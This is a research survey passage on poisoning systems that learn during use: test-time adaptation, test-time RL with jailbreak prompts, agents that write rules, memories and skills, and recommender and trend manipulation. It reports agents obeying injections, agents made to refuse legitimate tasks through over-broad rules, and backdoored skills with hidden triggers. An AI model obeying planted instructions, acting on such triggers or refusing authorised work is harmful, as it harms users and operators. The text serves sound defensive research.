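Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked six adaptation methods. For each batch of 200 images, they randomly picked a target image in the batch and a wrong label for it. They left the target unchanged and optimized the pixels of the attacker's images to make the model give the target that label. The test images came from standard collections with added corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The table gives the range of success rates across the six methods.

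| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10-C (10 labels) | CIFAR-100-C (100 labels) | ImageNet-C (1,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | Not reported | Not reported | 57.9–80.8% |
| 10 (5%) | 23.2–25.9% | 26.1–46.8% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 20 (10%) | 45.7–55.5% | 71.6–93.7% | 100% |
| 40 (20%) | 82.9–92.8% | 99.9–100% | Not reported |

The same technique can also worsen predictions for other users in general. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on other users' images from 48% to 79% when the model adapted only by recomputing its normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the attack designed to leave other predictions unchanged still succeeded more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about 2 points.

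The attacker in these white-box experiments is unusually powerful. They know the model's current weights and can see every other image in the batch, including the target. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example.

### Replacing the mean with the median

A single extreme value can move a mean any distance. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the mean in the normalization layer with the median, the middle value of the batch. If the attacker supplies less than half of the values, the median stays within the range of the honest ones, because otherwise more than half of all the values would lie on one side of it. With the median, the center in the invented example moves to about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

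On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, the median cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 84% to 19%. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images, it cut the rate from 98% to 0.4%. The attackers knew about the defense in both experiments. Without an attack, the median slightly raised the error rate, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C.

The proof does not cover everything the layer does. The range of honest values may be wide, and the attack on CIFAR-10-C still succeeded 38% of the time with 80 malicious images out of 200. MedBN also still computes $\sigma$ by averaging the squared distances from the center, so $\sigma$ remains at about 2.4 in the invented example. Park and colleagues tried using a median for $\sigma$ too, which defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

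Language models usually normalize each token's activation separately, so attacks on batch statistics don't transfer to them directly. Methods that carry an update from one input to the next are a closer parallel.

### Poison that stays in the model

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studied test-time adaptation methods with a less privileged attacker, who could not see the target model's weights, design or outputs. The attacker knew which adaptation method the model used and could train a substitute model on similar images. The attacker aimed to lower accuracy for everyone.

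In the most striking case, 10 poisoned images cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. The classifier used a method called DUA, which updates running averages of the normalization statistics after every image, much like the running center in the theory of drift. Images with added random noise were enough to attack DUA, so the attack did not require the substitute model.

The effect of poisoned inputs on a running average also fades as ordinary inputs arrive. In a test of DUA on blurred images, accuracy was 58% without adaptation. With adaptation, it was 44% after 500 ordinary images followed by 500 poisoned ones, but 66% when the poisoned images came first. An attacker would therefore have to keep sending poisoned inputs to cause lasting damage.

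Damage was also smaller when the attacker supplied only some of the inputs. When about a fifth of TENT's inputs were poisoned, accuracy fell by 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the type of image. Cong and colleagues tried four defenses against poisoning of another method, which trains the model to recognize how far an image has been rotated. Three ways of altering incoming images, including JPEG compression, failed. Training the model in advance on poisoned examples worked, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and made each pass through the training data take about 13 times as long.

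### A more realistic attacker

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier work had probably overstated the danger. Wu and colleagues' attacker could see other users' images, and Cong and colleagues' attacker could deliver all the poisoned images before normal use began. Su and colleagues gave their attacker only the model's initial weights and the answers to the attacker's own queries, and they mixed the poisoned images into the stream of ordinary ones. The table shows error rates on other users' images from CIFAR-10-C when the poisoned images were spread evenly through the stream.

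| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Most damaging attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

The older attacks had little effect on the newer methods. TENT remained vulnerable to a new attack, which maintains a substitute model by copying the target's answers and makes the poisoned images resemble ordinary ones inside the network. TENT's error under this attack was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a classifier that did not adapt. On ImageNet-C, however, TENT's error under the most damaging attack was 78%, still lower than the 82% without adaptation.

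Su and colleagues also added protections to plain entropy minimization one at a time. Skipping images the model was very uncertain about cut the error under the new attack from 73.9% to 35.9%. Requiring consistent predictions on altered copies of each image brought it down to 20.1%, about the level without an attack. The uncertainty filter helped less against poison that made the model confidently wrong, cutting the error only from 54.1% to 46.2%. Adding the consistency requirement lowered that error to 24.0%.

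A targeted attack can succeed while the average error stays low. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that causes errors only on images with a chosen mark, such as a patch on a photographed object. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time and withstood existing defenses. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so the operator had little warning. The attacker knew the initial weights but could not see other users' images, and the attacker's images had to be in the same batch as the victim's. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends test-time poisoning to federated systems, in which many clients personalize a model.

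### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a language model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, and TTRL treats the most common answer as correct. Responses that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The update then makes rewarded responses more likely.

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The answer 12 wins the vote. In a simplified form of the update, analyzed by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, each answer $a$ has a score, and the update changes that score in proportion to

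$$\frac{N_a}{G}\left(\mathbf{1}[a = L] - \frac{N_L}{G}\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses, $N_a$ is the number that gave answer $a$, and $L$ is the winning answer. The bracketed indicator is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. The score for answer 12 rises by $\frac{5}{8} \times \frac{3}{8} \approx 0.23$, while the scores for 15 and 9 fall by about 0.16 and 0.08. If the probabilities initially matched the votes and the step size were 1, which is far larger than in practice, the probability of 12 would rise from 62.5% to about 71%.

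This calculation does not depend on whether 12 is correct. Hwang and colleagues found that each question soon locks into one answer, often a wrong one if the question is hard. None of the 1,792 locked questions that they kept training on later switched to another answer. They did not study attacks, but a process that amplifies early leads is an obvious target.

### Jailbreak prompts among the mathematics problems

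Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of adding jailbreak prompts to the stream. They trained five models on competition mathematics problems and jailbreak prompts, with 60% as many jailbreak prompts as mathematics problems. They did this separately for three collections of jailbreak prompts, each time measuring ASR on other prompts from the same collection. Each cell gives ASR before and after training.

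| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Most models became safer, the opposite of what an attacker seeking harmful answers would want. Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. The rise from 82% to 94% fits that conclusion, but it is the only rise in the table. Two other models also answered most of the Llama Artifacts prompts before training, and one of them answered none afterward.

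They attribute the stronger effect on refusals to how TTRL counted votes. It took the last token of each response as its vote, and refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose a model refuses in only 20 of 64 responses, and all 20 end with the same token. If no more than 10 of the 44 harmful responses share a last token, refusal wins the vote. A mostly compliant model could therefore learn to refuse.

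Some of the changes in attack success rate (ASR) may have causes other than the jailbreak prompts. When Khattar and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics alone, its ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5%, further than it fell with the jailbreak prompts added. Starting values also varied, with Llama 3.2 1B beginning at 6% on WildJailbreak in the experiment with jailbreak prompts but at 20% in the mathematics-only one.

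The harm to mathematics was more consistent. In all 15 combinations, accuracy was 1.5 to 14 percentage points lower than after training without jailbreak prompts. In eight, it was also lower than before any training. In the training logs, models reused stock sentences across unrelated problems. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0. An attacker could therefore make a shared service worse for everyone even if the attack also made it safer.

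### Harmless prompts, combined prompts and a filter

Khattar and colleagues then replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 harmless instructions. ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose by 2 to 16 points for all five models, and mathematics accuracy was again lower than after training on mathematics alone. They suggest that rewarding a model for following instructions also makes it more willing to follow harmful ones. Screening out harmful messages, which stopped the escalating attacks on single conversations, would not prevent this.

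An attack designed for TTRL had a larger effect. Each prompt combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem, so a response could earn the reward through its numerical answer while also containing harmful text. On Llama 3 8B, prompts built with jailbreaks from Llama Artifacts raised ASR on JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45%, and mathematics accuracy fell to 3.3%. Prompts built with jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28k raised the same model's ASR only temporarily. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, only the JailbreakV-28k version raised ASR.

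A simple filter gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, it prevented both the change in refusals and the loss in mathematics when the added prompts were plain jailbreaks. It failed against combined prompts on both Qwen models because the responses to those prompts ended in a number.

### How much of the data an attacker would need

The attacker supplies three-eighths of the mixture when the added jailbreak prompts equal 60% of the mathematics set. This was only about 50 prompts, because the mathematics set was small. An attacker would have to send 60,000 prompts to reach the same share in a service that trained on 100,000 honest questions. As with a running center, a small private service would therefore be the easier target. In the experiments with combined prompts, the attacker supplied all of the training data.

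Training on the same prompts repeatedly also helped the attacker. The runs that measured the loss in mathematics used 350 steps of eight prompts each, so they trained on each prompt about 21 times on average. An attacker would have much less influence per prompt on a service that used each prompt once.

The number of malicious examples may matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found this for ordinary training, not for updates during use. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues attacked a jailbreak filter that learns from newly reported attacks. With 18 submissions, which produced about 1% of the training data, they made the filter block up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request. Nobody has established how few prompts would be enough to attack TTRL.

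The models were also small (0.5 to 8 billion parameters), and before training they solved only 6% to 24% of the mathematics problems. With a more capable model, the vote would more often favor the correct answer, which might limit the damage to its mathematics performance. A more capable model would probably also refuse plain jailbreaks more consistently, and the vote would then reinforce those refusals. But a low starting ASR does not guarantee resistance to combined prompts. Llama 3 8B had the lowest starting ASR of the five models on JailbreakV-28k and still reached 45%.

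## Experiments on agents that write their own rules and memories

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading files, sending messages or adding someone to a group. Many agents learn from experience without changing their weights, by writing notes about past tasks and reading the relevant ones before starting a new task. An attacker whose text influences those notes can affect later tasks without supplying any text during them.

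### How a written lesson becomes a control signal

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes SED, a defense for agents whose notes are security rules. After each task, a judge, which is a separate call to a language model, reviews the full record of the agent's actions and tool results. If the judge labels the record harmful, it describes what went wrong, and another call writes one or more rules. Each rule states when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond. SED files the rules in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. For each new task, it adds up to three rules that resemble the request, along with the general rules above them, to the agent's standing instructions.

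The stored rules are the state $s_t$. The review and the writing step form the update rule $U$, and the retrieved text is the control signal $u_t$.

SED works well against the attacks it was built for. With the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash, it cut the success rate of prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, from 49.0% to 0.42%. The agent still completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks. When attackers revised their jailbreaks after seeing the defended agent's replies, their success rate fell from 50% to 7.8% with one attack method and from 98% to 17.8% with another.

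These gains depend on rules that apply beyond the attack that prompted them. A rule tied to one attack's wording would miss the next variant, so SED leaves the wording out and writes broader rules to cover groups of related ones. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes another self-evolving defense, which is instructed to write the smallest set of general security rules. But a rule that is too general will also cover things users are entitled to do.

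### One injection, and a rule that was too broad

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could cause this deliberately. The attacker can only place text in material that the agent retrieves, which is an indirect prompt injection, and cannot edit SED's rules or speak to the agent as a user.

The experiment used AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack, a workplace messaging service. A hidden instruction told the agent, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did so. SED's judge correctly marked the record as harmful, and SED wrote a rule in response. The rule should have been to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it often treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

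Noor and Jiang then froze the rules and gave the agent five legitimate tasks, such as inviting a user or adding someone to a channel. They repeated the procedure ten times and compared the results with SED's after normal operation, which included one ordinary injection but not the membership injection.

| Test | SED without the membership attack | SED after one membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate membership tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
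| Runs with at least one refusal of a legitimate task | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The original injection succeeded in all six trials on an agent with no stored rules but failed in all 60 trials after the poisoning, so SED had learned to stop it. The poisoning harmed availability, because authorized users could no longer get the service to do something it should do. An attack on integrity would have caused the agent to take a prohibited action.

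The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The agent completed 52% of the legitimate tasks in a second batch of ten runs, compared with 36% in the first, but every run again fell below the result without an attack. All of these runs used the same five tasks and one kind of permission. A single attack broadened the rule as much as several of the same kind.

The effect faded as the agent handled more harmless tasks. Completion of legitimate tasks recovered to roughly 60–65%, but requests to add several people at once remained affected, and the rule stayed in memory. In the theory of drift, by contrast, every honest input pulls the running center back. SED stores nothing from harmless records, and none of its four filing operations deletes a rule when later experience contradicts it.

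### Where the attack stopped working

The attack requires the agent to obey the first injection. Nemotron obeyed it in 7 of 8 Slack tests and all 8 banking tests, and GPT-OSS 120B in 7 Slack tests and 6 banking tests. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never obeyed it, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted it in all 16 of its banking tests. These three models therefore produced no harmful record for SED to learn from.

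This limit protects the agents that need SED least. Le and colleagues left GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 out of one comparison of defenses because attacks on those models rarely succeeded even without a defense. Agents that often fall for injections have the most to gain from SED, but they are also the easiest to poison. A resistant model might still fall for a better injection, and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

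Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways of corrupting SED, all of which failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instruction copied into a rule, but the writing step turned it into a defensive rule.
- They added extra memories to crowd out a useful rule. SED retrieves by relevance, so the rule still ranked highly.
- They planted related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe general one. The merged rules kept or strengthened the protection.
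- They put false reports of harmful actions into tool results. The judge checked what the agent had done and was fooled in none of 10 cases.
- They split a harmful act into harmless-looking steps. The judge recognized the combined harm in all three cases.

Some of these tests were small, and no successes in 10 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about one in four. But together they suggest that SED's weak point is how far it generalizes from genuine attacks, and that its judge and storage are harder to corrupt.

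### Over-broad rules without an attacker, and two remedies

The judge sometimes made a mistake that had a similar effect. It marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, including adding an internal colleague and summarizing a restricted channel for someone authorized to read it. SED could then write a restrictive rule from ordinary work. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens, so it may be rare, but an operator who finds an over-broad rule can't assume that someone planted it.

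The experiments included two remedies that act when SED writes a rule. One gives the writing step a similar but legitimate example along with the attack, so that the rule has to distinguish between them. The other checks whether a proposed rule is too broad before storing it. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the same type, and the check tests whether the rule would block them. The check also looks for rules about adding people or granting access that make no exception for requests from the user. A rule that fails is rewritten up to twice and must still detect the original attack.

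| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| With a paired legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| With the breadth check | 88% | 60% |
| Without the attack | 100% | 100% |

On Nemotron, the original injection still failed in all 60 trials with either remedy. The breadth check left 15 proposed rules alone, narrowed nine and failed to narrow one. Requests to add several people succeeded in 8 of 10 runs with the breadth check, compared with 3 of 10 with a paired example. The difference between the remedies' overall scores on Nemotron could be due to chance, and they ranked in the opposite order on GPT-OSS.

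The GPT-OSS figures also don't match the reported setup. Noor and Jiang say they counted only two tasks for that model and ran each condition ten times. Twenty trials can only give multiples of 5%, so 44% and 72% must come from a different number of runs or tasks. If the figures include tasks that GPT-OSS also failed without SED, they would overstate the damage from the attack.

Neither remedy restored normal service. In some cases the agent refused even though the rule contained the correct exception, which no check on the rule's wording would catch. The breadth check was also designed for membership tasks, so an operator would need similar checks for payments, file sharing and every other permission an attacker might pick.

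*Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose memory entries each hold the conditions for blocking a type of attack and the conditions for allowing a similar harmless request. The guard can also revise or delete an entry after refusing something harmless. In its main tests on agents, it refused 7–14% of harmless tasks, compared with 28–53% for other guards that learn through memory.

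Poisoning harmed Membrane mostly by making it refuse more harmless requests, even though the guard was designed to avoid over-refusal. In the fuller figures that Noor and Jiang quote, 20% poisoning raised these refusals from 10.8% to 15.4% and attack success from 2.1% to 2.5%. Choi and colleagues call Membrane stable under poisoning because attack success changed by less than one percentage point, but that measure does not include the added refusals.

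### Poisoning a library that many systems share

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense of the same name that protects agents with a library of small detectors and writes new ones when an attack gets through. On a set of 200 new injection attacks, four added detectors cut the success rate against the agent OpenClaw from 77.0% to 38.5%. CAITLYN also has an optional service for sharing detectors between operators. An over-broad detector would do more harm if it were shared this way.

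Liang and colleagues recognize that an attacker could pose as an ordinary participant and submit invented attacks or corrupted detectors. These might cause false alarms, or let real attacks through, on every system that installed them. The safeguards are sensible. Sharing is off by default, submitted detectors never activate automatically, and each must pass automated tests and a review by a human expert. But the case for these safeguards rests on argument, because they did not run a poisoning campaign against the review process. They call this an open research question.

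Their other measurements do show how easily a defense of this kind writes over-broad rules. To pass verification, a new detector has to catch every sample of the attack and flag no more than one of five harmless texts. In the experiment with the 200 attacks, where nobody was trying to poison the library, 24 detectors passed, and a further filter removed 20 of them as too broad.

Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could read the four new detectors. The attacker rewrote 38 of 113 blocked attacks so that they got through. CAITLYN then learned from those 38 and caught them all, but false alarms on harmless text rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. An attacker who kept supplying new variants might be able to push false alarms higher without touching the shared service. The experiment covered only one such round, and CAITLYN's default limit of ten learning runs a day would slow the attempt.

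### Correct experiences that teach the wrong method

Agents that keep notes to improve their work face a different danger, because they record what succeeded as well as what to avoid. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access and submits unusual problems, each with a solution that is correct for that problem but would fail on most others. Each problem also comes with a plausible warning that something terrible will happen if the method is not used. When the agent reflects on these cases, it may store the methods as general rules.

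A filter that looks for errors or malicious instructions finds little to flag in OEP, because each solution is correct. On mathematics problems, an auditing model that screened for harmful or false content kept the success rates of four other attacks below 15%, but only reduced OEP's from 59.1% to 40.3%.

The table shows accuracy for two agents when they learned from normal experience and when they learned from the attacker's cases.

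| Task | GPT-4o, simple agent | GPT-5.4, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.4% → 40.3% | 98.9% → 28.6% |
| Medical questions | 87.1% → 42.9% | 93.1% → 69.4% |
| Tool use | 98.3% → 86.8% | 100% → 96.5% |

In the tool-use domain, the attacker wanted to waste the victim's money, and the average number of steps per task more than doubled for both agents. After 50 further harmless queries, the attack still succeeded 72% of the time in that domain.

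The warnings accounted for most of the attack's success. On mathematics with GPT-4o, it succeeded 59.1% of the time with them and 14.6% with the correct solutions alone. OEP's rules thus make the agent too cautious. It avoids the normal method because its notes associate that method with disaster, and it gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. SED learns only from records that its judge marks as harmful, which may push its rules toward caution in the same way, though neither study tested this.

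For OEP, Wang and colleagues assume that the notes feed into later, independent sessions. If each user had a separate memory, an attacker with an ordinary account would damage only their own service. The attack was weak when the attacker's cases made up a small share of the batch that the agent reflected on, and strongest when they made up all of it. Honest data dilutes the attacker's cases, as it does with a running center, so a busy service that reflects on large mixed batches should be harder to attack.

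### Skills with a hidden trigger

Some agents store longer lessons as skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. An attacker may want a skill that works normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase or mark, appears in a task. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes TBA, which plants such a skill using only submitted queries. Lin, Wu and colleagues developed a stronger version called BadEvolve in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026).

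In BadEvolve, the attacker adds 20 tasks, along with their reference answers, to those the agent learns from. The attacker cannot see the agent's model, skills or work records, but knows which learning system the agent uses and can practice on a copy of that system. All 20 tasks contain the same instruction about what to do when the trigger is present. As the agent works through them, the component that writes its skills stores the repeated pattern as a useful procedure.

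In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the agent add something to its output, such as a malicious link, while still completing the task. Across four learning systems and three sets of tasks, BadEvolve succeeded on 79.6% of tasks with the trigger, compared with 37.6% for TBA. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, so an operator monitoring ordinary performance would probably not notice a problem.

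In those tests, the victim and the attacker's practice copy both used the open model Kimi K2.5. Practicing on other models did not weaken the attack. In the four settings where Lin and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 81.9% when the models matched.

Making the agent give wrong answers was harder. In tests on questions about tables with one learning system, the trigger caused Kimi K2.5 to get 80.0% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 54.1%. The poisoned skill presented the corruption as an ordinary step in the solution.

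This attacker has more power than OEP's because they supply the reference answers, which help decide what the agent counts as success. They, or someone working with them, must also get the trigger into a later task. *SkillPoison* (2026) uses real, verified successes instead of false answers. It gets the agent to store a behavior that was appropriate in those cases as a general skill, which the agent later applies where it is harmful.

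Lin and colleagues separate four steps in an attack that plants a rule. The agent must store the rule, load it for the right task, and follow it, and following it must produce the intended result. A change that helps with one step can make another fail. In one case, changing the poisoned tasks raised the share of trials in which the agent stored the rule from 40% to 80%, but the agent then never loaded it.

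### One poisoned result, five memory systems

The same issue arises when an agent stores ordinary memories rather than formal lessons or skills. An email might falsely say that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address, and the agent might store this as a preference. Memory manipulation has also occurred in real products, but researchers can trace each step in controlled tests.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 155 sequences of tasks. The attacker adds text to a single tool result and has no further contact with the agent. The main test ran GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, with five memory systems, on 93 sequences. Each cell shows two results, the first for a plain attack text and the second for one that another language model had improved through trial runs with the same memory system.

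| Memory system | Poison stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 20% → 30% |

Four of the five systems stored the poisoned content nearly every time, so the differences between systems arose mostly after storage. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had kept the attacker's text exactly, but its search returned other facts. Even when the agent retrieved the plain text, it carried out the attacker's aim in only about a quarter or less of those tasks.

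An agent that acted on a poisoned memory might also record what it had done, creating another memory with the same content. With the improved text, 63% of A-MEM's poisoned retrievals included at least one memory created this way. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always remove the poison.

Memory that already held a lot of harmless material was harder to poison. After about 48 earlier conversations, and with tasks from several domains mixed together, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks for any system and none for Letta. But a low rate per task can still matter over a long period. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of those runs.

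*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared two complete agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS 120B. Attackers got their text into OpenClaw's memory 34% of the time and into Hermes's 67% of the time. Once stored, the text influenced a related later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

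Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its memory into the standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search. Both Hermes behaviors make an agent more helpful over long projects, so an operator who restricts them loses some of the benefit of memory.

When four injection detectors screened the incoming text, the best one caught 84% of attacks that contained telltale instructions or repetition, but only 43% of those written as plausible facts or records of past work.

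### Refusals or the attacker's chosen action

The effect of a poisoned lesson depends largely on what the agent is trying to write. SED's writing step turns a harmful record into a prohibition that keeps the subject of the attacker's instruction but not the instruction itself. The attacker can therefore influence what the agent refuses, but has not been able to make it act. A system that writes skills looks for procedures that worked, and may include an attacker's step in the procedure it saves. General memory may keep the attacker's text almost word for word, so the agent could carry it out later.

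The attacks also differ in the verdict on the original experience. In the attack on SED, the judge correctly labeled the event as harm, and false reports did not change that label. In BadEvolve, OEP and *SkillPoison*, the experience passes as a success. An attacker who wants a particular action therefore needs the agent to count the experience it learns from as a success, while one who only wants refusals can succeed even when the defense correctly identifies the attack.

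Refusals can still serve a more specific aim, such as keeping an intruder in a channel. A rule against membership changes could do this if it also stopped an administrator from removing the intruder's account. Noor and Jiang tested only additions and invitations, so it is unknown whether their rules would also block removals.

A rule with an exception for legitimate requests is less likely to block users, but an attacker who could influence the exception might use it to get attacks past the rule. Poisoning raised attack success against Membrane only slightly, which suggests that this is difficult, at least with the one kind of poisoning tested. Exceptions are safest when they are based on examples the operator controls, since examples from live traffic could come from the attacker.

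## Observation: recommender systems and deployed assistants

Nearly all the attacks described so far took place in a laboratory. Attacks on recommender systems in public use have a longer record. These systems have adjusted themselves from user behavior for decades, and a high place in their lists is worth money, so people have had reason to attack them. The record for AI assistants is much shorter and comes largely from the companies that sell them.

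### How clicks become rankings

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts to show people and learns from how they respond. When an item gets many clicks, the system ranks it higher, so more people see it and some of them click on it too. The click counts are the stored state $s_t$, and the ranking is the control signal $u_t$.

A ranking affects what honest people do next, unlike the running center in the theory of drift. An attacker can therefore use fake clicks to raise an item's rank, which may then attract real clicks.

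### Fake profiles and fake co-visits

Many recommenders show each person what similar users liked. In a fake-profile attack, the attacker registers many accounts and has each one give a high rating to the film the attacker wants to promote. The accounts also rate popular films, because a profile that rated only the promoted film would not resemble any real user's. The system then matches the fake accounts with ordinary viewers and recommends the film to those viewers. According to *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020), an attacker can plan these profiles with data collected from the public website.

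Other recommenders compare items. *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a co-visitation graph, which links two items when someone visits one soon after the other, for instance within ten minutes. The system treats these co-visits as evidence that the items are related. In a fake co-visitation attack, the attacker fabricates co-visits so that the system treats the items as related.

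Suppose the page for product A shows the three products most closely linked to it, and an attacker wants product T to appear there.

| Product | Total visits | Co-visits with A | Co-visits as a share of total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8,000 | 400 | 5.0% |
| C | 6,250 | 250 | 4.0% |
| D | 6,000 | 120 | 2.0% |
| T | 30 | 0 | 0% |

If the system ranks products by the number of co-visits, the attacker needs 121 fake co-visits to move T ahead of D. But this ranking favors products that are popular everywhere, so the developer might rank by the last column instead. A single fake co-visit then gives T a share of 1/31, or 3.2%, which is enough to displace D. This correction, meant to help little-known products, makes the attack much easier unless the system also requires a minimum number of co-visits.

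Once T is on the list, the attacker may be able to stop. If A gets 10,000 visits a week and 1% of those visitors click on T, T gains 100 genuine co-visits with A each week. Meanwhile, D has lost the place on the list that brought it visitors.

Sellers have a financial motive to manipulate recommender systems. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which fake clicks link a low-quality product to a popular one to raise the low-quality product's sales.

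### A week of fake visits to four live services

Zhang and colleagues tested fake co-visits on YouTube, the review site Yelp, the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and the Chinese app store 360 App Market. They chose pairs of items in which the first item's page did not yet recommend the second. A program then ran repeated sessions, visiting both items in each, usually for a week. On YouTube, it watched each video for two minutes and waited about a minute between sessions. It varied its timing and periodically changed its network address to make the visits harder to filter out.

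For some pairs, the program visited without logging in, and the researchers checked whether the recommendation appeared for everyone. For others, it used an account, and they checked whether the recommendation appeared for that account.

| Service | Pairs linked for everyone | Pairs linked for the account that made the visits |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average, across nine accounts |
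| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The YouTube results fit the theory of drift, since the attacker can supply much of one account's history but only a tiny part of what all visitors watch. Popularity also seems to have mattered. The seven pages where the attack worked for everyone had 75,700 views on average, compared with 2.43 million for all the pages tried. But seven pages is a small sample, and on 360 App Market the attack worked on popular apps too.

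Stronger signals had more effect. For another 100 pairs of YouTube videos, nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in each pair, and 15 of the pairs became linked for everyone.

Some of these links might have formed without an attack. Recommendations change on their own, the researchers had picked pairs of similar items, and they describe no untouched pairs for comparison. The near-total failure on Yelp shows that a week of fake visits is not always enough, but it doesn't show how often new links appear by chance on the other sites. Like the tests on commercial routers, the experiment shows that outsiders could manipulate real products, but it is not evidence that any had done so.

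### Fake trends on Twitter

One of the largest measurements of manipulation by real attackers concerns Twitter's list of trending topics, which ranked phrases by recent activity. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found more than 19,000 fake trends, promoted by more than 108,000 accounts. Some of the accounts were fake, and attackers had taken over others from real people. These fake trends made up at least 20% of the top ten global trends.

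*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes a distinctive pattern in which groups of accounts post a phrase in bulk, usually within a minute, and delete the posts before the phrase reaches the trending list. The same accounts then take part in further attacks. One trend that was plainly spam reached first place in Turkey and eighth worldwide.

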